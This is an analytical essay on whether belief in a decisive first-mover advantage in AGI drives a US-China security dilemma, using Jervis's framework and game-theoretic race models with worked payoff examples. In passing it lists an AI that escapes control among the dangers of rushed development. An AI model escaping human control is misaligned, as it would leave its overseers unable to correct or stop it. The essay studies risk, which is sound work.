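# Belief in a Decisive First-Mover Advantage and the AI Security Dilemma

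## The security dilemma and the idea of a decisive lead in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It might soon be followed by superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists and company heads think the first state to build either one could disarm its rivals or outgrow them for good. They usually have the United States and China in mind.

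Two states that want only to be left alone can still end up racing to build AGI if advisers tell their leaders that whichever state reaches it first will be able to disarm the other. Neither wants to disarm the other, but each has to consider what happens if it waits and the other does not. Promises from the other side offer little reassurance, because even leaders who mean them cannot bind their successors. So both hurry, and each takes the other's hurry as a reason to go faster.

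### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The term comes from John Herz, whose *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) traced the problem to anarchy, the lack of a higher authority to protect groups from one another. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the rest, who then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues. Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time and, as *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming the suspicion behind it.

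In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asks of the security dilemma, "why are we not all dead?" He answers that the dilemma varies in strength. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anybody, but before the First World War, Britain could not keep its shipping lanes open without a navy large enough to raid any other state's coast and cut off its trade.

According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, "the super", in which the two sides disagreed about how much a Soviet lead would matter. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand one. Supporters answered: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe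 becomes all but certain."

### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argues that two things decide how bad the dilemma gets. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If fifty cents is enough, the state answers a rival's extra dollar with fifty cents, the rival responds with twenty-five, and their combined extra spending levels off at two dollars. If it takes a dollar fifty, each response is larger than the spending that prompted it, and the build-up has no natural stopping point. In a crisis, the question is whether a state does better to attack or to wait to be attacked, given the forces both sides already have.

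Jervis's second variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Forts cannot move, so a state that buys only forts gives its neighbours some evidence that it does not plan to invade them, and they get warning if it starts buying something else. Tanks and aircraft are harder to classify because they can be used for both attack and defence. Combining the two variables gives four situations, and Jervis describes a nuclear version of each.

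| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offence from defence** | "Doubly dangerous". States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and do best by attacking. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's forces. | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Nuclear version: land-based missiles that are hard to destroy, and a shared belief that limited nuclear war is impossible. |
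| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of attack. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side can hunt effectively. | "Doubly stable". Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side cannot hunt effectively. |

No state can defend itself against nuclear weapons, yet Jervis treats their effect as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. This is because two rivals can both have a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Neither then has to match the other's every purchase, and neither gains by shooting first. The threat of retaliation protects both sides. A working missile shield, or a reliable way of finding the other side's submarines, would weaken that threat and free its owner to attack. AI that made possible a disarming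 strike (an attack that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them) would therefore move nuclear powers from the right-hand column of the table, where defence has the advantage, to the left.

Leaders can also be wrong about which situation they are in. Jervis's closest match for the worst box is Europe before 1914, where governments thought that whoever moved first could gain an insurmountable advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence the advantage. He concludes that the powers could have been in the "doubly stable" box had they understood their own weapons. This may be a little generous, since elsewhere in the article he writes that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces for most of the decades before the war, which would put Europe in the top right box. The defence has the advantage in both boxes, but the governments acted as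 if the offence had it.

### Striking first and arriving first

Discussions of a first-mover advantage in AI tend to conflate the advantage of striking first in a war with the advantage of reaching a technology first. A first-strike advantage matters in a crisis, when both sides already have their forces and whoever shoots first does better. A state gains a technological lead in peacetime, over years, by finishing the work before its rival. Either advantage can exist without the other. The armies of 1914 had broadly similar equipment but still expected to gain a great deal by moving first. The first state to put missiles on quiet submarines makes itself safer without acquiring any new reason to attack.

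Jervis's offence variable covers only the advantage of striking, but a technological lead can have much the same consequences if leaders think it would be decisive. Where offence dominates, a state cannot rely on its own defences or wait for clear evidence of what its rival intends. Neither can a state whose leaders believe that the first to AGI will disarm the second. Jervis wrote that the dilemma is at its most vicious when "the only route to security lies through expansion", and replacing "expansion" with "arriving first" makes the sentence describe the AI case. His question of price also applies to AI. The trailing state could let its rival go first if it could later cancel the rival's gain for less than the rival had spent, but it has to race now if it could never cancel the gain at any price.

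The substitution is imperfect because a lead in AI endangers a rival only while it lasts, and once both states have the technology, defence may regain the advantage. A race also leaves time for bargaining, copying and theft, which a first strike does not. Yet the fear of losing the race can itself give a state a reason to attack. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

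AI looks bad on Jervis's other variable almost regardless of what anyone believes about leads. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so inspecting one means intruding on the other. Sarah Kreps adds that progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot count it as they could count missiles.

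Kreps concludes from this that a faster, more visible race could be safer than a slow, murky one, since ambiguity is what frightens rivals. That seems right if AGI becomes what she pictures, shared infrastructure for forecasting how crises will unfold. It is less convincing if leaders think the winner could disarm the loser. In that case, a trailing state that could clearly see its rival's progress would mostly learn how little time it had left before it could be disarmed.

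### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz for Convergence Analysis. How large an advantage this requires depends on the situation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating may be much harder than threatening to destroy. Between two rivals, the standard is somewhat lower than world domination. A lead is decisive if it is large and lasting enough for its holder to disarm the other or dominate it permanently, and many first-mover advantages fall far short of that.

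The idea that a lead in AI would be decisive combines four claims, about how large the gain would be, how fast it would arrive, how long it would last, and whether its holder could use it to control a rival. A leader can believe some of these claims and doubt the rest.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects several of the boldest claims about the size of the advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire. The comparison is weaker than it looks. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), participants objected that the Spaniards had also relied on disease, hostages and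 many local allies.

An actor that starts with more resources needs a smaller productivity gain to outcompete the rest of the world. One estimate in that discussion was that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain. A state that already produced a quarter of the world's output would match everyone else combined if it tripled its output and theirs did not grow.

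The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a given head start produces. Suppose one state is six months ahead. If capability, by whatever measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. People who expect AI systems to take over AI research, and so speed up their own improvement, therefore also tend to expect short leads to matter. Aschenbrenner thinks that during such rapid improvement "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's discussion, agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

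A lead gained quickly may not last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become durable, and Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning that once AI does the research, the gap between first and second can only grow. But this holds only if the second state cannot obtain the first one's work. Brundage doubts that leading companies can yet stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing it, and expects other states to stay close behind by default. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of the technology.

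Advocates of racing give the least attention to the claim that a lead can be converted into control, and it may be the weakest of the four claims. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are evidence against a plan to spread American values by force, but weaker evidence against a plan only to destroy a rival's missiles or data centres, because destroying them is easier than governing a country.

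A government with a decisive advantage might not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, which may help explain such restraint. This offers a rival little reassurance, because the rival also has to worry about the next government.

All four claims have to be true. A leader who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the others held, would put the chance of all four at about 24 per cent. That may be enough to make the leader race, if not racing means a one-in-four chance of losing the country's independence. The relevant factor is therefore perceived decisiveness, meaning how likely and how large a leader believes the advantage to be.

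Even a high estimate alone is not enough to decide policy. Mateusz separates the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough from the claim that trying to build it is still the country's best option once rivals react. The security dilemma matters for the second claim because the attempt may provoke the race it was meant to win.

### Disarming and outpacing

A lead in AI might become decisive in two ways. The leader could disarm its rival by using AI to destroy or disable the rival's forces, or to defend itself so well that those forces no longer matter. Or it could outpace the rival without attacking, if its economy, science and arms industry grew so much faster that the rival could no longer compete.

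Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts ascribe to AGI. Unstoppable military and cyber attacks, and a defence against large-scale nuclear attack, would help a state disarm its rivals. Explosive economic growth would help it outpace them. Tools for manipulating a rival's political system could help with either.

The routes depend on different parts of the claim. Disarming a rival requires a very large gain that arrives before the rival can adapt, though a gain lasting some months would be enough for a government willing to use it. Outpacing a rival can begin slowly, as long as the gap never closes. A leader could therefore accept the political scientist James Fearon's argument that AGI is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike possible, and still fear a rival's lead for economic reasons.

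### Whether it is true, who believes it, and what each side thinks the other believes

Whether leaders believe a lead in AI would be decisive matters more for predicting what they do than whether it actually would be. Jervis holds that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability. Mueller applies this to AI, arguing that for deterrence, the real effects of reaching AGI matter less than what leaders expect those effects to be.

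Even a government that privately dismisses the idea of a decisive lead in AI has to plan for a rival that takes it seriously, since that rival will race and might attack. Jervis writes that in 1914 each side knew the other also saw an advantage in moving first, and this made both more afraid.

Governments are often poor at this kind of guessing. When US Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended the North Atlantic Treaty in the Senate in 1949, he assumed Moscow knew the alliance was defensive, and suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. Beliefs about military advantage can also become partly true because governments hold them. Jervis argues that if either superpower believed a larger nuclear arsenal mattered, it would matter in bargaining, because the side with more weapons would stand firmer. He adds that the weaker side could remove much of that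 advantage by convincing the stronger that it saw no meaningful difference between the two arsenals.

No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. Technical and strategic analysis can only forecast whether a lead would be decisive. Game theorists use formal models to work out what rational states would do given certain beliefs, but the models don't show whether anyone holds those beliefs. In crisis exercises and surveys, researchers can vary what people believe and observe what they choose, but the participants are seldom heads of government and nothing real is at stake. Speeches and strategy documents are more direct evidence of belief, but officials and executives also play up a race to win budgets or avoid regulation. What they spend and build is harder to fake. In historical cases, the weapon's real effect eventually became clear. History is also the best source on what one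 government thought another believed, but this evidence usually emerges only when archives open, decades after the decisions were made.

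## Game models of the decision to race

A leader who believes that the first state to reach AGI could disarm the rest still has to decide how fast to develop it, and the best speed depends on what the rival does. Game theorists model such decisions by assigning each outcome a number for how much a state values it, then working out each side's best choice. Nobody has measured what reaching AGI first would be worth, so the numbers are assumptions. A government can use such a model to learn how much of the pressure to race comes from believing that a lead would be decisive, and what else would reduce that pressure.

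### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the American research organisation RAND, present one of the simplest of these models in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They treat the arrival of AGI as a sharp break from existing AI and assume that exactly one of two countries will develop it first. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race by moving resources from safety to speed.

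The winner receives a payoff *A*. The other country receives *B*, which covers whatever it gains by adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country races, both lose *c*, whichever one wins. This is the expected harm from rushed development, such as an AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

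Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, while one that races can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other, racing is better by

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The part before *c* is the racing reward, *g*. It equals how much racing improves a country's chance of winning, 0.5 − *x*, times how much better winning is than losing, *A* − *B*.

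If the rival races, holding back gives *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, and racing gives 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*. The rival's racing already imposes the shared cost on both countries, so *c* is in both payoffs and cancels out. Racing is better by *g*, however large *c* is.

So a country always does better to race if its rival is racing, and *c* matters only when the rival holds back. If *g* is larger than *c*, the country does better to race in either case. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer mutual restraint. If *c* is larger than *g*, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a "coordination game". Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

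Belief in a decisive advantage increases *A* − *B* because it makes winning look better and losing look worse. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, which fits poorly with a decisive advantage because a disarmed country could easily end up worse off than it began. The algebra also holds if *B* is negative, and the pressure to race is then greater.

But even an enormous prize gives a country little reason to hurry if haste barely improves its chances of winning. When the slower country's chance of winning, *x*, is still 49 per cent, a prize gap of 1,000 produces a racing reward, *g*, of only 10. Since *x* cannot fall below zero, *g* can never exceed half the prize gap, so restraint is stable whenever the shared cost is larger than that.

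### The same race with a softer landing for the loser

In this example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The racing reward is 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than the shared cost. Each cell below gives country 1's expected payoff, then country 2's.

| *B* = 20 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

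If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

If the loser keeps its independence and soon shares in the benefits, *B* might be 60 instead. With everything else unchanged, the racing reward would then fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8.

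| *B* = 60 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 80, 80 | 62, 78 |
| **Country 1 races** | 78, 62 | 70, 70 |

Racing against a restrained rival now gives a payoff of 78, while holding back gives 80, so restraint is stable if both countries expect it. The game changes at *B* = 50. With *B* still at 20, raising *x* to 0.4 would also cut the racing reward to 8, and doubling the shared cost to 20 would have a similar effect without changing the reward.

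In the second table, holding back gains a country 2 if its rival also holds back but loses it 8 if its rival races, so a nervous government might well race anyway. Persuading both governments that losing would be tolerable makes restraint possible, but they could still end up racing and getting 70 each. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, which would let each country show the other that it was holding back.

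The leader can raise *B* by sharing some of what it learns. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research in return for the leader's other discoveries. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. They argue that this can succeed where cash would fail. Once far enough ahead, the leader would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this, whereas shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race. But they find that when being first is very valuable and smaller advances are also valuable, the bargain works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

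### Why expecting AGI soon weakens cooperation

In a second version of the RAND model, the two countries choose their pace every round instead of only once. Each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability and ends the game. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI.

When the game is repeated, a country can punish its rival for racing. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. Assume also that the payoffs are those in the first table, where a one-time choice leads to racing, and that there are no interim returns. A country then expects 60 if it keeps to the deal. Breaking the deal yields 66 if AGI arrives in that same round, before the rival can respond, and 50 otherwise.

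If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cheating is worth 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6, and the deal holds. If the chance is 70 per cent, cheating is worth 61.2, and the deal fails. The break-even chance is 62.5 per cent, which is *c* divided by *g*. The threat of punishment therefore deters cheating only if the race is likely to last long enough for the punishment to take effect.

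A round here represents the time a rival needs to notice cheating and react, so the danger depends on how soon AGI is expected compared with how quickly each side can detect a sprint. Two governments that expect AGI within two years could still sustain a deal if they would spot a violation within weeks, but probably not if detection would take a year.

The returns that countries earn before AGI arrives can encourage either restraint or racing. If mutual restraint is more profitable than mutual racing during this period, a long wait for AGI gives both countries more to lose by racing. But if a lone racer earns a great deal from its faster AI in the meantime, each country is more tempted to race.

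Abraham and colleagues also solve a version without punishment, in which each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Suppose the numbers are the same as before and a country earns 2 more per round by holding back than by racing alone. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is below 25 per cent. This assumption favours restraint, since a country that speeds up would normally expect to earn more before AGI arrives.

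They list a slow arrival of AGI among the things that help cooperation, but under their own inequality it helps only when *g* exceeds *c*. When the shared cost *c* is larger, rushing does its damage when AGI arrives, so an early date strengthens the case for restraint. Short timelines make cooperation harder for governments that already think the prize outweighs the danger, and these governments are also the most likely to believe in a decisive lead.

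### How much the sides dislike losing, and how much they know

In the RAND model, a country chooses only whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose a safety level, meaning how many precautions it takes. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner gets a successful AI with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

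A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to *A* − *B* in the RAND model, and it would be close to 1 for a government that expects a winning rival to disarm it.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the rival no longer gains by cutting its own precautions, because a better chance of winning would not make up for the extra danger. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 per cent.

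The formulas give the following risks of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have. The figures are for a technology in which the largest possible gap in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

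Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Neither does a technology that rewards risk-taking over skill, and in the extreme case teams take no precautions. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is at least 60 per cent in all three columns.

More surprisingly, information about capability can give a team a reason to cut corners. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that caution might lose it the race, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win.

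This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They confirm that total ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. But they find that letting states see each other's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads reliably win. In their main example, the balance tips when a lead worth a tenth of all one's precautions gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In a race with more luck than that, openness is safer, because many pairs of states discover that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. (They call this property of the contest "decisiveness", which has nothing to do with whether the prize is decisive.)

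Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States spent far more money on speeding up the work.

These findings are compatible with the case for verification because they concern a different kind of knowledge. Knowing how capable a rival is can hurt in these models, whereas in the RAND model it helps to know whether the rival has chosen to race. Inspectors in a real AI laboratory would probably learn both.

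### Dangers that spill over to everyone

Unlike the models above, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a state that falls behind wait and catch up. Two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and their knowledge grows unpredictably over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival has already ended the race.

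Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, where *e* is enmity and is below 1. Each state would therefore rather lose than have a disaster, but still risks one. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity never lowers the danger.

The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too crude to have much chance, and the danger then rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology is fairly good, it gambles on deploying early. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can compete with a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level have reason not to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner who is somewhat behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

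This makes the common advice to stay ahead less reassuring for a state that believes a lead would be decisive. In this model, a lead big enough to make the rival give up is safe, and a tie often is too. A moderate lead over a capable rival that dreads losing can be more dangerous than either. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning this result into a rule about helping one side or the other, and suggest that reducing enmity may do more good.

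Because a disaster would harm both states, a leader that expects the laggard to act recklessly has another reason to win quickly, even at some risk of causing a disaster itself. Ordinary competition lacks this motive. When Stafford and colleagues change the model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the motive disappears, but the main results remain because a valuable prize is enough to make states take risks with safety.

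Safer technology doesn't always make a disaster less likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions straight away if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and if they draw level, both use only the modest version. Cutting the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though large improvements in safety do reduce the danger.

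### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion of the group. It starts from real options theory, the branch of finance that studies when to make irreversible investments. In that theory, greater uncertainty and costlier mistakes usually strengthen the case for waiting. Tan argues that a winner-takes-all race to AGI reverses this.

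Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it turns out safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each state if it doesn't, and *S* the loser's share of the prize. The state that deploys first expects

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the other expects

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice between them. The state prefers to lead when *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

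Suppose AGI is worth 40 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. It costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 200, whoever deploys. The state that deploys has an expected payoff of 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and the state that follows has one of −40. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −178 and −200. Deploying is better than following by 22 in both cases, even though its expected value is negative. A state would deploy first if AGI were worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5 when the loss from ruin is 200, and above 262.5 when it is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", which widens as the loss from ruin grows.

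He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a nuclear strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, whereas holding back in his AGI race protects nobody.

The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model, although Tan regards his result as a departure from it. When a rival races, *c* drops out of the RAND comparison just as *D* does here. The two models differ on whether mutual restraint is possible. Abraham and colleagues start before the race, while Tan starts with the race under way and, as he says, takes the rival's acceleration as the default. If a state in his model declines to deploy, its rival deploys the same AI at the same moment, with the same chance of ruin.

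The conclusion may not hold if that assumption is even slightly wrong. Suppose that when one state holds back, there is some chance that the other does too, and that both then get zero. Holding back is the better choice if that chance is above 55 per cent with ruin at 200, or above about 11 per cent with ruin at 1,000. A larger catastrophe then makes the case for caution much stronger. Tan has shown that fear of catastrophe can't restrain a state that is certain its rival will go ahead, but the model doesn't establish whether governments are that certain.

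The same caveat applies to his forecast about "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating. An earlier version of the paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), predicts that they will fail, because a state that learns that *D* is larger has no new reason to wait. But the state would have a new reason if the accident also made its rival more likely to wait. Tan also argues that fear could speed up the race, because a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's will see a worse catastrophe as a stronger reason to win.

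His remedies change the payoffs. One is to give the loser a share of the prize. A half share ends the race to deploy first, whatever the cost of ruin. With the numbers above and a ruin cost of 200, about 44 per cent would be enough to eliminate the suicide region. He also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AI privately liable for the damage, though it is hard to see who could enforce this against a superpower.

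### What the models assume

In each of these models, the modeller assumes a large prize. Tan sets the loser's share near zero because he expects AGI to give the first state dominance in every field, an idea for which he cites Bostrom. The claims about size, speed, durability and control that would make a lead decisive all go into a single number before the analysis begins. If those claims are wrong, the algebra is still correct but does not describe the actual race.

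Abraham and colleagues also assume that the danger, a shared cost *c*, is the same whether one country races or both do. They mention that this could be wrong, but the assumption matters more than they suggest. In the first table, suppose that *c* is 10 when one country races but 30 when both do. Mutual racing is then worth 30 to each country, less than the 34 that a country gets by holding back while its rival races. The game becomes chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other holds back. They dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but that dismissal depends on the fixed cost.

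Most of these models also end when one state wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. It models two companies whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's, with no prize for reaching any level of capability first. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both companies depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies only race. When it is moderate, they may race or show restraint, and when it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

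A large enough danger can thus rule out mutual racing altogether, which it never does in the RAND model. One reason is that the company in front sets the level of danger for both, so it can gain by pausing until safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems for a time, since a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Much of the pessimism in Tan's model comes from its finish line, which Fudenberg and Koh's model lacks. They think their results might extend to the United States and China, but a government that believes in a decisive lead thinks there is a finish line, so it is unlikely to find their model persuasive.

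The RAND model treats the two countries as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops this assumption in a model where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The stakes can also differ: if losing would be ruinous for one state but only unpleasant for the other, the first races whatever its rival does, and the second races in response. The RAND model also assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, which real governments seldom do.

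Finally, each country in these models is a single decision maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the companies that build AI. In practice, the head of a company might expect a larger share of the prize than the public would get, and count only a small share of the damage. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to companies only because it ends their profits, and note that restraint would be easier for companies that cared about the wider harm. Two governments could therefore be in the situation of the second table, where restraint is stable, while the companies on their territory are in the situation of the first.

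## What doubt changes in the models

The calculations below use the payoffs of the RAND model, in which both governments hold the same beliefs, but add doubt. Abraham and colleagues leave that step to future work, so these results are not theirs.

### How much trust restraint requires

A government seldom knows whether its rival will hold back. Let *q* be the probability it gives to that. With a racing reward of *g* and a shared cost of *c*, racing is better by *g* − *c* if the rival holds back and by *g* if the rival races. On average, it is better by

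*q*(*g* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*g* = *g* − *qc*

Restraint is therefore the best choice only if *q* is larger than *g*/*c*.

In the earlier example where the loser fared better, *g* was 8 and *c* was 10, so each government had to be 80 per cent confident in the other. If both came to think that the gap between winning and losing was worth 20 instead of 40, *g* would fall to 4, and 40 per cent confidence would be enough. An inspection agreement that left each side 60 per cent sure of the other would be enough only in the second case. Doubt about a decisive lead can thus make up for weak inspection, but only once *g* is below *c*, because above that point the required confidence, *g*/*c*, is more than 100 per cent.

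### How much doubt is enough

Few leaders are certain whether a lead would be decisive. Let *p* be the probability a leader assigns to its being decisive. Suppose that *A* − *B* is worth 80 if the lead is decisive and 10 if it is not, with *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 10 as before. The expected gap is then 10 + 70*p*, and the racing reward is 0.2 times that, or 2 + 14*p*. When *p* is above 57 per cent, the reward exceeds the shared cost, and the government races whatever it expects its rival to do.

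That threshold depends heavily on how bad losing a decisive race would be. If the decisive gap is worth 1,000, the racing reward is 2 + 198*p*, and racing becomes the better choice in every case once *p* is above about 4 per cent.

| Chance that a lead is decisive | Trust needed if the decisive gap is 80 | Trust needed if it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 23% | 60% |
| 10% | 34% | No amount is enough |
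| 24% | 54% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 90% | No amount is enough |
| 60% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The 24 per cent row shows the leader from the first section, who gave a 70 per cent chance to each of the four claims behind a decisive lead. This leader races when the prize is larger, but with the smaller prize can still hold back if the rival seems slightly more likely than not to do the same. To fall below the 4 per cent threshold, a leader would have to give each claim less than about a 45 per cent chance.

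An adviser who talks a leader down from 50 to 10 per cent may therefore achieve a great deal or nothing, depending on how bad the leader thinks losing the race would be. If the leader sees losing as a serious setback, the trust required falls from 90 to 34 per cent. If the leader sees it as the end of the country's independence, 10 per cent is still far too high.

The 4 per cent figure rests on an odd pair of numbers, though. A government that values its independence at 1,000 would presumably also dread a great-power war or an AI that escaped control, yet *c* is still only 10. If *c* were 100, the threshold would go back up to about 49 per cent.

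### When only one side doubts

Suppose one government is sure a lead would not be decisive, so winning is worth 100 to it and losing 90. Its racing reward is 2. Its rival is sure a lead would be decisive and has a racing reward of 16, which is more than the shared cost, so the rival races. The first government then gets 83 by holding back and 85 by racing, so it races too. If both governments had doubted that a lead would be decisive, each could have held back and got 95.

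The doubter has no illusions about the prize, but once its rival is racing, even a small reward is enough.

As in the game of chicken described earlier, the result changes if a second racer adds to the danger. The doubter then holds back if the added loss exceeds its own *g*, which is 2 here, compared with 16 for a believer. Doubt alone doesn't produce one-sided restraint in this model, but it greatly reduces the added danger needed to produce it. The drawback is that the believer then races alone and wins 70 per cent of the time.

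*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds a similar divide in a bargaining game about conflict in general. When losses from conflict are small and the first mover gains a lot, aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down.

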